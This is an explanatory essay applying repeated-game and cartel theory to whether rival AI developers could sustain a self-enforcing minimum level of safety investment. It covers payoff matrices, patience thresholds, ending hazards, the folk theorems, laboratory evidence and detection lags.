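# Repeated-game conditions for a self-enforcing safety floor among AI developers

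## A shared safety floor as a repeated game

A safety floor is a minimum level of safety effort that rival AI developers all agree to keep while competing in everything else. The proposal responds to the worry that, in a race, a company that spends time and money on making its systems safe may fall behind one that does not. If every company reasons this way, all of them spend less on safety than they would like. A government could impose a floor by law. Without a law, the floor lasts only as long as each developer finds it worth keeping. An agreement needs no court or regulator if no party gains by breaking it, given how the others would respond. Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing. The theory of repeated games, which economists have long used to study cartels, gives conditions under which such an agreement holds among parties who interact repeatedly and can react to each other's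 past actions.

The question became practical in 2026. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories held that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, called for developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.

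### What the developers would agree to

To set a safety floor, developers need to choose what to measure. They could promise a share of their compute (the chips and data-centre time on which they train and run models), a number of staff who work only on safety, or a minimum period of testing between the end of training and release. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the work that such promises would support: safety and security tests during development, studies of a system's social effects before release, and a readiness to delay a release or abandon a project that fails. In the paper's terms, a company cooperates when it maintains some acceptable level of investment in this work and defects when its investment falls below that level. Companies that cooperate in this sense still compete in research and products.

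Safety work costs money, and the delay it causes may hurt a company more than the expense. The first company to release a technology can win customers who later find it hard to switch, and can get scarce hardware, data and researchers before its rivals do. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first is not always an advantage, since a latecomer can borrow from the leader's research and often does better as a result. Their analysis covers the cases where it is.

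In that case, a developer that keeps the floor alone bears the whole burden and falls behind its rivals. If everyone keeps it, everyone slows by about the same amount and their ranking hardly changes. The ranking also hardly changes if everyone cuts safety, as Askell and colleagues point out, but every company then has a riskier system. So rivals who agree on nothing else may still all prefer that everyone keep the floor.

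*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. These remarks are consistent with preferring mutual restraint to a mutual race, but they commit neither company to anything and don't show what either would do if its rivals slowed down first.

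### A single round

Suppose two developers each decide every year whether to keep the floor or cut, which means falling below it and moving the resources saved to capabilities. The table gives their yearly payoffs, with the row developer's first. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real company's profits.

| | Rival keeps | Rival cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | 10, 10 | 0, 16 |
| **Cut** | 16, 0 | 4, 4 |

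Each developer gets C = 10 if both keep the safety floor and N = 4 if both cut below it. If only one cuts, it gets D = 16 and its rival gets 0.

If its rival keeps the floor, a developer gets 16 by cutting and 10 by keeping. If the rival cuts, it gets 4 by cutting and 0 by keeping. Cutting is better either way, so in a single round both cut and each gets 4, although each would have gotten 10 if both had kept the floor. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the same term for the AI companies' position.

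Cutting is the better choice here however much a company trusts its rival to keep. Askell and colleagues write p for the probability that a company assigns to its rival's cooperation, and compare the expected value of the two choices. With the payoffs above, keeping is worth 10p and cutting is worth 16p + 4(1 − p), or 12p + 4. Cutting is ahead by 4 if the rival is certain to cut and by 6 if the rival is certain to keep.

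If lawsuits and lost customers lowered the payoff for cutting alone from 16 to 9, keeping the floor would be the better choice whenever p is above 0.8. The developers would then face a coordination problem, in which each prefers to keep the floor if it is confident enough that the other will. Fudenberg and Koh find this structure in *Racing to Ruin* when the risk of disaster is high relative to the profit from further development. Each firm then prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

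The payoffs can also depart from the dilemma in the other direction, so that both players earn more when both are unsafe than when both are safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which a player earns 1 per round when both play safe, 2 when both play unsafe, 2.4 for being unsafe alone and 0.6 for being safe alone. Unsafe play is again better in every round whatever the other player does, and the game becomes a dilemma only when the chance that an unsafe player loses everything is counted. Over a whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Mutual safety is therefore the better outcome only if the risk of losing everything exceeds about 13%. A developer that thinks the risk is small may see nothing to gain from a safety floor, even if everyone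 keeps to it.

Amodei doubts the premise for another reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he describes a "race to the top" in which recruits who choose Anthropic for some responsible practice say so to the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take an interest in the practice. If this effect is strong, a developer that cuts loses talent and perhaps customers, and 16 is too high. The evidence is Amodei's own account of his company's recruiting. He also grants that the commercial race to the bottom is very real, and most of his essay argues for legislation, which suggests he doesn't think the race to the top is enough.

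The payoffs of 10, 16, 4 and 0 describe the harder case, in which restraint benefits both developers but each still has a reason to abandon it.

### The same round, year after year

Developers release model after model and watch what the others release. A repeated game represents this as the same round played over and over, with no last round that the players know of in advance. In the simplest version, each player sees everything that has happened so far before choosing again. A strategy in such a game specifies what a developer will do after every possible history of play, including histories that nobody expects to occur.

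One of the simplest strategies is grim trigger, in which a developer keeps the floor until it sees anyone cut, then cuts forever. Suppose the rival plays grim trigger and discovers a cut at the end of the year in which it began.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from keeping | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Payoff from cutting | 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Running total, keeping | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
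| Running total, cutting | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |

The developer gains 6 from the cut in year 1 and loses 6 in every later year. It has therefore lost the whole gain by the end of year 2, and it falls another 6 behind each year after that.

This sum treats a payoff in year 4 as worth the same as one today, but companies value later payoffs less and may doubt that the arrangement will last until year 4. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight that a developer puts on a payoff one period ahead. With a yearly δ of 0.8, the losses of years 2 and 3 weigh 4.8 and 3.84 from the standpoint of year 1, which together already exceed the gain of 6. With a δ of 0.3, all the later losses together weigh less than 2.6, so the developer gains by cutting. The threshold lies between these two values of δ and depends on C, D and N.

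A threat works only if the other side believes it. Game theorists therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which every threat would be worth carrying out if the other side defied it. Grim trigger passes this test in the running example if the developers are patient enough. After a breach, each developer expects the other to cut permanently, and against a rival that cuts, cutting brings 4 a year while keeping brings 0. A developer that threatened to close its own business if its rival cut would fail the test, because it would rather stay open and get 4 a year than close and get nothing.

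Askell and colleagues conclude that a single-round model makes the problem look worse than it is, since repetition gives companies a reason to cooperate early, build trust and avoid retaliation. They warn that safety effort comes in degrees and that a company may fall short unintentionally. An agreement may also define a breach too vaguely for the other companies to know when to respond. If AI progress is very rapid, the race may resemble a single round after all.

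### Why cartel theory applies

A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to keep prices high or output low. Two petrol stations on the same road earn the most together if both charge a high price, but either could take nearly all of the other's customers by charging slightly less. Competition law forbids such agreements, so a station whose partner cheats cannot sue. Each station keeps its price high only because of how it expects the other to respond to a cut. Economists who study cartels therefore ask how quickly members notice cheating, how they tell it from bad luck, and whether they would carry out a price war. Developers who share a safety floor face the same questions.

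They may also have no court to enforce an agreement, for much the same reason. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies from even demonstrably beneficial cooperation, and Felstead (2026) suggests in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. An agreement that companies sign openly may still carry no penalties and name no agency to supervise it, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026.

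The comparison with a cartel is limited because a safety floor restrains cost-cutting rather than sales. A petrol station that cheats has to post a lower price where rivals can see it, but a developer that cheats spends less on work its customers never see. Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers can judge how safe complex AI systems are, so the market may give rivals little sign of a breach. The distinction between restraining cost-cutting and restraining sales is not sharp, though. A minimum testing period delays sales, and the limit on the rate of progress that Amodei proposes alongside common standards is close to a limit on output.

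A developer that cheats on a safety floor may also endanger itself. A firm that undercuts a price cartel harms its partners and pleases its customers, but a developer that cuts safety may raise the chance of a disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models such a disaster as permanently ending both firms' profits.

The advantage from cutting may also last longer for an AI developer than for a petrol station. When a price war ends, petrol stations can raise their prices again and carry on much as before. A developer that cuts for a year may end up with a better model and more customers, and Amodei writes that AI systems have begun to speed up the building of their successors. Year 2 is then a different game from year 1. The running example leaves this out by giving every year the same payoffs.

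### Whether a floor can hold, will hold and ought to hold

A floor can hold if some equilibrium exists in which everyone keeps it, though other equilibria may also exist. In the running example, patience makes the floor possible, but "always cut" is a subgame-perfect equilibrium however patient the developers are, because a developer that expects its rival to cut every year does best by cutting too.

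Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a similar result by another route. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety work advances at a fixed rate, and the danger begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of that work. The paper compares racing, in which firms develop at full speed, with pacing, in which firms that are level at the limit of what safety work supports develop no faster than that work advances. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint pacing is not, and when the risk is high, the reverse is true. In between, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

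Whether a floor will hold thus depends partly on expectations and institutions, and precedent is a better guide to these than algebra. Askell and colleagues mention two American schemes of industry self-regulation, Responsible Care in the chemical industry and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One explanation is that it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions, which means the scheme is not purely self-enforcing.

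A safety floor can hold for decades and still be a bad idea. A stable price cartel, for example, benefits its members and harms their customers. Fudenberg and Koh note that some critics warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the firms already in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial rivalry drives a race to the bottom, but asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and observes that the company calling for restraint is currently winning the race. Stability can even be a sign of a weak floor, since the easiest floor to maintain is one that requires so little that a developer gains almost nothing by breaking it.

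American competition law condemns some agreements outright, as illegal per se, and judges others under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. An article in Lawfare proposes that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission tell companies that good-faith safety research will be judged under the rule of reason. Developers that agreed on a safety floor would then have to show that it improves safety, and a floor that merely kept newcomers out would be hard to defend.

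## How much the future must count

Grim trigger deters a developer from cutting only if the developer cares enough about the years in which it would be punished for it. How much it must care depends on C, D and N.

### The patience threshold

Suppose the rival plays grim trigger. A developer that keeps the floor every year gets C each time. A payoff t years ahead has weight δ^t, so the whole stream is worth

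C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ).

If the developer cuts in the first year, it gets D once. The rival then cuts forever, the developer's best reply is to go on cutting, and the stream is worth

D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN / (1 − δ).

Keeping is at least as good as cutting when

C / (1 − δ) ≥ D + δN / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, which rearranges to δ(D − N) ≥ D − C, and so to

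δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

In the running example this is 6/12, or 0.5. A developer that plans to wait until year 5 to cut faces the same comparison then, so the condition covers every date at which it might first cut.

The numerator, D − C, is what a developer gains in the year it cuts. The denominator is that gain plus C − N, the loss in each later year. The table changes one payoff at a time.

| | Gain from cutting (D − C) | Yearly loss afterwards (C − N) | Lowest δ |
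|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |
| D rises from 16 to 22 | 12 | 6 | 0.67 |
| D falls from 16 to 12 | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
| C rises from 10 to 12 | 4 | 8 | 0.33 |
| C falls from 10 to 8 | 8 | 4 | 0.67 |
| N rises from 4 to 7 | 6 | 3 | 0.67 |
| N falls from 4 to 1 | 6 | 9 | 0.40 |

C has the strongest effect because it enters both columns. Adding 2 to C lowers the threshold to 0.33, while taking 2 off D lowers it only to 0.40 and taking 2 off N only to 0.43. Cheaper safety tests raise C, so they may do more to sustain a floor than an equal reduction in the payoff from cheating. A higher N makes the floor harder to sustain, because developers who do fairly well in a race have less to fear from returning to one.

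The condition does not include the payoff of 0 to a developer that keeps while its rival cuts, because grim trigger players never expect to receive it. Real developers might, and in experiments this payoff matters a great deal.

### Interest and endings

A company has two reasons to give next year's payoff less weight than this year's. Money now is worth more than money later, which the ordinary discount rate r captures. The interaction may also end by next year because one developer wins decisively, leaves the field or is taken over. The ending hazard h is the yearly rate at which this happens.

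If h is constant, the chance that the interaction is still going after a time Δ is e^(−hΔ). With h = 0.5 that chance is 61% after one year and 37% after two, and the interaction lasts two years on average. Ordinary discounting multiplies a payoff by a further e^(−rΔ). The discount factor for a period of length Δ is therefore

δ = e^(−(r + h)Δ) = e^(−ρΔ),

where ρ = r + h is the effective discount rate. With r = 0.1 and h = 0.5, ρ is 0.6. A quarterly δ is then e^(−0.15), about 0.86, and a yearly δ is e^(−0.6), about 0.55. (These rates are as illustrative as the payoffs.) If rivals need a full year to discover and answer a cut, the floor in the running example barely holds, since 0.55 is only just above 0.5. With no ending hazard the yearly δ would be 0.90.

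Believing that a decisive breakthrough is near therefore has the same effect as impatience. Suppose one developer has r = 0.6 and expects the rivalry to last forever, while another has r = 0.1 and puts h at 0.5. The first wants quick returns, while the second may care a great deal about the 2040s but doubts that its rivals will still be around to retaliate. Both have the same δ, so they behave the same way. The second developer already thinks about the long term, so urging it to do so wouldn't help.

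A voluntary floor could similarly become harder to hold if developers expect regulation soon. Once a government makes the floor compulsory, a developer that cut earlier gets 10 a year like everyone else, so its rivals can punish it only until then. Unless the law also penalises past cuts, the yearly chance that it passes adds to h.

All of this assumes that a developer's payoff after the game ends does not depend on whether it cut beforehand. A prize for the winner would break that assumption and make cutting more tempting than the formula implies.

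### Stock listings

A stock market listing could make a developer less patient. Shareholders may demand higher returns, which raises r. They may also replace the managers or sell the company to an owner who is not committed to the floor, which raises h. The margin in the running example is thin enough that if r rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the yearly δ would drop to 0.497 and the floor would fail.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October 2026 that it had filed for a listing. Its shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) described as a record $81.3 billion. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* had suggested that the company would probably have to either put shareholders first or adopt a share structure that leaves the founders in control.

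Anthropic took the second course. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust, so the risk of a hostile takeover or shareholder revolt adds very little to Anthropic's h.

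The protection that lowers h may also raise r. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated mission, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to discount the stock. A company whose shares sell at a discount pays more to raise money. Any such discount was hard to see on the first day of trading, when shares priced at $83 opened at $111.50, as Moran (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*.

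Control of the votes doesn't reduce what Anthropic owes, though. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 times its yearly revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic isn't short of money yet, since only $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months and it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. But it made these commitments in expectation of growth that hasn't happened yet, and a year of slower sales would probably hurt it more than r = 0.1 implies.

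On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company gives up nothing by making such a pledge. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, however, the commentator thezvi reads the company's registration document as saying that Anthropic will bring in embedded evaluators on its own but will pace development only if the rest of the industry does. He also reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI systems that improve their own successors, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this. If Anthropic's managers believe that, their h is high whoever owns the shares.

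### Short forecasts

A forecast of when the rivalry will end implies a value of h. If the hazard is constant and the median forecast is T years away, h is ln 2 / T, or about 0.69/T. The table uses r = 0.1.

| Median time until the interaction ends | h | Yearly δ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.39 | 0.23 |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 2 years | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 5 years | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| 20 years | 0.03 | 0.87 |

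With a threshold of 0.5 and a year to discover a cut, the floor can hold if the median is more than about 14 months away. Whether advanced AI is five years off or twenty makes little difference, since both leave δ far above the threshold. Disagreement about the next two years matters much more. The condition also has to hold for each developer separately, so if one expects the end in five years and the other in one, the second will cut and the floor will fail.

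In September 2026 Amodei warned that an AI system able to direct a swarm of agents in seizing the whole internet might be only six to twelve months away (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). If that range is taken as the median time until the rivalry ends, the yearly δ is between 0.23 and 0.45, which is too low to sustain the floor in the running example.

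That reading is too literal. Amodei was describing what a system could do, and companies might go on competing long after such a system exists. Suppose the median forecast for a capability is a year away, and its arrival has a 25% chance of ending the rivalry. Then h is about 0.17 and the yearly δ is 0.76. Deriving h from a forecast of advanced AI therefore also requires the probability that its arrival ends the rivalry, which may be harder to estimate than when it will arrive.

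The date when the rivalry ends may also depend on what developers do. Moran quotes Amodei's hope that slowing down could give developers "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Suppose the median time to the end is two years while both developers keep the floor and one year as soon as either cuts, and that neither earns anything after the end. Keeping is then worth about 28 and cutting about 19. If the median were one year whatever they did, keeping would be worth about 18 and cutting would still be worth about 19. A floor that delays the end gives rivals more time to retaliate, which helps make developers patient enough to keep it. This works only if the floor slows capabilities down and developers want to delay the end.

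### The folk theorems

The threshold of 0.5 applies to one arrangement, in which both developers keep the floor every year. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) restates a far more general result from *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971). The result covers any game with finitely many players and any feasible payoffs that give every player more than some equilibrium of the single round does. If players discount the future little enough, the infinitely repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which those are the average payoffs.

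Payoffs are "feasible" if some combination of choices, or some mixture of combinations, produces them. The average is (1 − δ) times the discounted value of the whole stream of payoffs. The proof uses a general form of grim trigger, in which everyone does their part until someone deviates, and then everyone plays the single-round equilibrium forever. Friedman considered only Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing its strategy alone, but his strategies also pass the stricter test.

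Fudenberg and Maskin allow harsher punishments. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin prove that any feasible payoffs strictly above both minimax payoffs are the average payoffs of some subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1. After a deviation, both players hold each other to the minimax for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original plan. If either deviates during the punishment, it restarts.

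With three or more players this method can fail, because one set of actions may not punish everyone at once. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore add a condition called full dimensionality. The set of feasible payoffs above the minimax must have as many dimensions as there are players, which lets the group reward the players who carried out a punishment without rewarding the one they punished. In their counterexample, three players always get the same payoff, and no subgame-perfect equilibrium yields an average below 1/4, although any two players can hold the third to 0. Developers who compete for customers don't have identical payoffs, since one can gain while another loses.

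Both theorems assume that the same game repeats with no known end, and that everyone knows the payoffs and sees what the others have done. Players can also coordinate on a public random event, such as a coin toss they all watch. Without one, they can only approximate some of the average payoffs.

In the running example, the minimax payoff is 4, because a developer can always get 4 by cutting when its rival cuts. Permanent cutting is therefore the harshest possible punishment, and no other strategy can sustain the floor every year if δ is below 0.5.

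### Too many equilibria

Unfortunately, the theorems also allow many other outcomes. If the developers are patient enough, they can keep the floor every year in equilibrium, for an average payoff of 10. They can also keep it every other year, for an average near 7, or never, for an average of 4. Real safety effort comes in degrees, so there may be one equilibrium in which everyone devotes 5% of compute to safety and another in which everyone devotes 20%.

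Some of these equilibria need less patience than the floor itself. Suppose one developer cuts in odd years and the other in even years, so that each gets 16 and 0 alternately. In a year when a developer is supposed to keep, its current and future payoffs are worth 16δ / (1 − δ²) if it keeps, and 4 / (1 − δ) if it cuts and triggers permanent cutting. Taking turns is therefore an equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/3. With a δ of 0.4, the developers cannot hold a common floor but could still alternate, and one of them would be below the floor every year.

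So patience isn't enough. Developers must also settle on one equilibrium among many, and they will rank the equilibria differently if some floors cost one company more than another. Economists often get past this difficulty by making the testable assumption that firms reach an equilibrium where no other outcome would make all of them better off.

### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments cannot run forever, so experimenters end the game at random. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability that the subjects know, a method that Frechette and Yuksel (2016) describe as standard. That probability serves as δ, so in these experiments δ comes entirely from the ending hazard, which is also the larger part of ρ in the running example.

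In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) surveyed experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas and pooled their data. Their 2016 manuscript draws on 15 papers, 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. Each pair of subjects plays one whole repeated game together and sees every choice, then subjects play more games, mostly with new partners. Dal Bó, Fréchette or both co-wrote the papers that supplied 67% of the choices, but they report that their main results also hold in other researchers' data.

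The table gives their statistical estimates of how often subjects cooperate in the first round of a game. The estimates are for payoffs that put the patience threshold at 1/3.

| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First repeated game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Experienced subjects cooperate much more when δ is higher, as theory predicts, but beginners hardly respond to it. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found about four times as much cooperation with a δ of 0.75 as in single-round games. Cooperation was also higher in games with a random end than in games with a fixed number of rounds and the same expected length, so people respond to the random end as well as to the number of rounds.

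Meeting the patience threshold seems necessary for cooperation but is clearly not sufficient. Dal Bó and Fréchette report in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that when δ is too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium, cooperation declines with experience and settles at a low level. By the seventh game in the pooled data, 14% of subjects cooperate in the first round when the threshold is not met, and only 49% when it is. Results varied widely among treatments that met the threshold. In one with a δ of 0.875, 86% cooperated, while in another with a δ of 0.75, cooperation was very low.

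The second treatment differed in the loss to a subject who cooperated while the partner defected, which was eight times the benefit of mutual cooperation. The patience threshold does not depend on this loss because it assumes that the partner will play grim trigger, but a subject who isn't sure of that has to worry about it. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore also use a stricter test called risk dominance. Cooperation is risk-dominant if grim trigger does better than constant defection against a partner who is equally likely to play either.

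With the payoffs of the running example, and after multiplying everything by 1 − δ, grim trigger is worth 10 against grim trigger and 4δ against a rival that always cuts. Always cutting is worth 16(1 − δ) + 4δ and 4 respectively. At even odds grim trigger is better if

10 + 4δ ≥ 16(1 − δ) + 4δ + 4,

which holds when δ is at least 0.625. The yearly δ of 0.55 falls between the two thresholds. The floor is an equilibrium, but a developer must be about 76% sure that its rival will play grim trigger before it prefers to do the same. Subjects in this intermediate zone cooperated about as rarely as subjects who played a single round.

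Many subjects did not cooperate even when cooperation was risk dominant. By the seventh game, 56% cooperated in treatments where it was risk dominant, compared with 16% in the rest. In one risk-dominant treatment, with a δ of 0.875 but a large loss for cooperating alone, only about a third cooperated. Rates were high only where cooperation was the better choice even for someone with little confidence that the partner would cooperate.

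Subjects' experience in earlier games also affected whether they cooperated. A subject whose last partner had opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next one. A previous game of 15 rounds instead of 5 added about 6 points. Dal Bó and Fréchette think subjects may be revising their beliefs about how many people cooperate, which would mean that two groups facing identical payoffs could develop opposite habits.

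The comparison with AI developers is loose. The subjects were individuals in a laboratory who knew δ exactly and saw every choice. A developer has to guess h and may have to guess what its rivals are doing. Developers also don't get fifteen practice games, although they may have learned something about one another from earlier promises. They are in their first game, where the laboratory estimates show only a weak response to δ.

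The required confidence depends heavily on how long a cheat can go unanswered. If rivals discover a cut and respond within three months instead of a year, δ in the running example is 0.86, and a developer needs to be only about 11% sure of its rival for grim trigger to be the better choice.

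## Detection lag and the frequency of interaction

A developer that cuts in secret gets D until its rivals find out and respond effectively. The detection lag, L, is the time from the start of the cut to that response. Suppose reviews are error-free, so rivals who find a breach are certain of it. Whether a developer gains by cutting then depends on L.

### The longest tolerable lag

Let payoffs build up continuously, so that 10 a year means 5 in six months. A developer that keeps the floor forever has a stream worth C/ρ. A developer that cuts gets D a year until time L and N a year from then on, which is worth

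[D(1 − e^(−ρL)) + N·e^(−ρL)] / ρ.

Keeping is at least as good as cutting when

D(1 − e^(−ρL)) + N·e^(−ρL) ≤ C.

This rearranges to e^(−ρL) ≥ (D − C) / (D − N). Taking logarithms gives the tolerable lag L*, the longest lag at which cutting still does not pay:

L ≤ L* = (1/ρ) · ln[(D − N) / (D − C)].

The condition is equivalent to the patience threshold, because e^(−ρL) is the discount factor for a period as long as the lag. In the running example, (D − N) / (D − C) is 12/6 = 2, and its natural logarithm is 0.69. With r = 0.1, the tolerable lag depends on the ending hazard as follows.

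| Ending hazard h | ρ | Tolerable lag L* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 6.9 years |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 2 years |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 14 months |
| 1 | 1.1 | 7.6 months |
| 2 | 2.1 | 4 months |

The longest delay between cheating and punishment that would still deter cheating is almost seven years if developers expect to compete forever, and four months if they expect the rivalry to last six months on average (h = 2).

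L* also depends on the payoffs. If cheaper safety tests raised C from 10 to 12, the tolerable lag at h = 0.5 would grow from 14 months to 22 months. If D rose from 16 to 22, the tolerable lag would shrink to 8 months.

### What the lag consists of

More frequent interaction makes cooperation easier only if it shortens the time developers take to respond to a cut. A shorter period has a discount factor closer to 1, so developers who release a model every month should find it easier to cooperate than developers who release one a year, but only if each release shows whether the others have kept the floor. If developers make decisions every week but learn of a cut after a year, a developer that cheats still collects D for the whole year.

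That time has three parts. Rivals wait for the next review, confirm what it found, and then respond by moving staff and compute to capabilities until the cheat's payoff falls to N. Suppose confirming takes six months and responding takes three. A developer that knows the schedule will cut just after a review, so the wait is the full interval between reviews.

| Reviews | Wait | Confirm | Respond | L |
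|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 months |
| Quarterly | 3 | 6 | 3 | 12 months |
| Twice a year | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 months |
| Yearly | 12 | 6 | 3 | 21 months |

At h = 0.5 the tolerable lag is 13.9 months. The longest review interval that passes is just under five months, so quarterly reviews pass and yearly reviews fail.

Going from quarterly to monthly reviews triples the number of reviews and saves only two months. Halving the time needed to confirm a breach saves three months, without adding reviews that could raise false alarms. At h = 2, no review schedule is frequent enough, because confirming a breach and responding to it take nine months, more than twice the tolerable lag. Developers in that position would have to agree beforehand on what counts as proof and have their response ready.

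Surprise reviews help a little. Reviews that are equally likely on any day deter cutting when they come every five and a half months on average. Developers can't time a cut to follow a random review, so the lag they face is sometimes much shorter than average.

These figures hold only if each review covers the whole period since the last one. If inspectors see only what is happening on the day they visit, a developer can cut its safety work after one review and restore it before the next. Quarterly reviews would then miss the cut, however quickly rivals could respond. A floor therefore needs records that developers can't rewrite, such as logs of which jobs ran on which chips.

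### Cooperation when news arrives late

Most of the early theory of repeated games assumed that players see each other's actions immediately. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2014), in *Delayed-response strategies in repeated games with observation lags*, drop that assumption and prove that players can still cooperate. In their simplest case, every player learns what happened in a given period within K periods.

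They then divide the game into K + 1 "threads". If periods are months and K is 11, there are twelve threads, with all the Januaries forming one game and all the Februaries another. In January a player looks only at what happened in earlier Januaries, and by then everyone has seen last January's play. Each thread is therefore an ordinary repeated game with no lag, except that its players wait a year between rounds, so its discount factor is δ^(K+1) instead of δ. With a lag, players can still reach any payoffs that sufficiently patient players can reach without one, but they have to be more patient.

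In the running example, the monthly δ is e^(−0.05), or 0.951. With 13 threads, the discount factor within each is 0.522, which is above the threshold of 0.5. With 14, it drops to 0.497, so the floor fails. The maximum detection lag is therefore between 13 and 14 months, which agrees with the formula for L*.

The folk theorem describes the limit as players become very patient, and a lag can do more harm at the discount factor δ that developers actually have. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) studies fixed delays that differ between pairs of players. The theorem still holds with these delays, but in one example they leave fewer equilibria over a range of discount factors.

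In the model by Fudenberg and colleagues, every observation carries a timestamp, so a player who learns that its rival cut also learns when. They also consider lags with no upper limit, including a small chance that news never arrives. Players then can't be sure that everyone is informed, however long they wait, so they wait until everyone very probably is. The results for this harder case cover two players who see each other's actions almost perfectly, and larger groups whose members can send each other messages every period.

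### Stigler on secret price cuts

The idea that slow detection undermines an agreement is older than these models. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that a cartel's main difficulty is finding out who is cheating. Secret price cuts tend to disappear once the other members detect them, because those members match any cut that isn't withdrawn.

In Stigler's view, a cartel that detects cheating slowly has to settle for less. It can set prices only a little above the competitive level, so that members gain little by undercutting them, or limit the agreement to areas where it can detect cheating well. The developers in the running example can likewise settle for a lighter floor. Suppose this floor gives each developer 8 a year when both keep it, and gives 10 to a developer that cuts alone. L* is then 22 months, so yearly reviews, with their lag of 21 months, are just frequent enough.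 The developers can enforce this floor, but it requires less, and each of them gets 8 a year instead of the 10 they would get if both kept the original floor.

Stigler also worked out why cheats prefer large customers. If a rival has a probability p of hearing about any one secret discount, it hears of at least one out of n with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, a discount to one big buyer will probably stay secret, but a seller that gives discounts to 100 customers is caught 63% of the time, and one that gives them to 1,000 is almost certain to be caught.

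The same calculation applies to a company's employees. If each person who knows of a cut has a 1% chance of revealing it, the cut has a 63% chance of being revealed when 100 people know about it and a 10% chance when ten do. This assumes that employees decide independently, which colleagues rarely do. Cancelling a large testing programme is therefore riskier for a developer that cheats than quietly giving the testers fewer chips, which fewer people would know about.

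Stigler thought that cartels must usually infer a price cut from a member winning customers it would not otherwise have won. The equivalent sign for a safety floor is a developer's models improving faster than expected, but better research could also cause that. Stigler also thought that inspecting a member's accounts gives only limited assurance and that there is ultimately no substitute for learning the prices from buyers, but a developer that skips a safety test has no buyer who could report it.

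### How cartels shortened the lag

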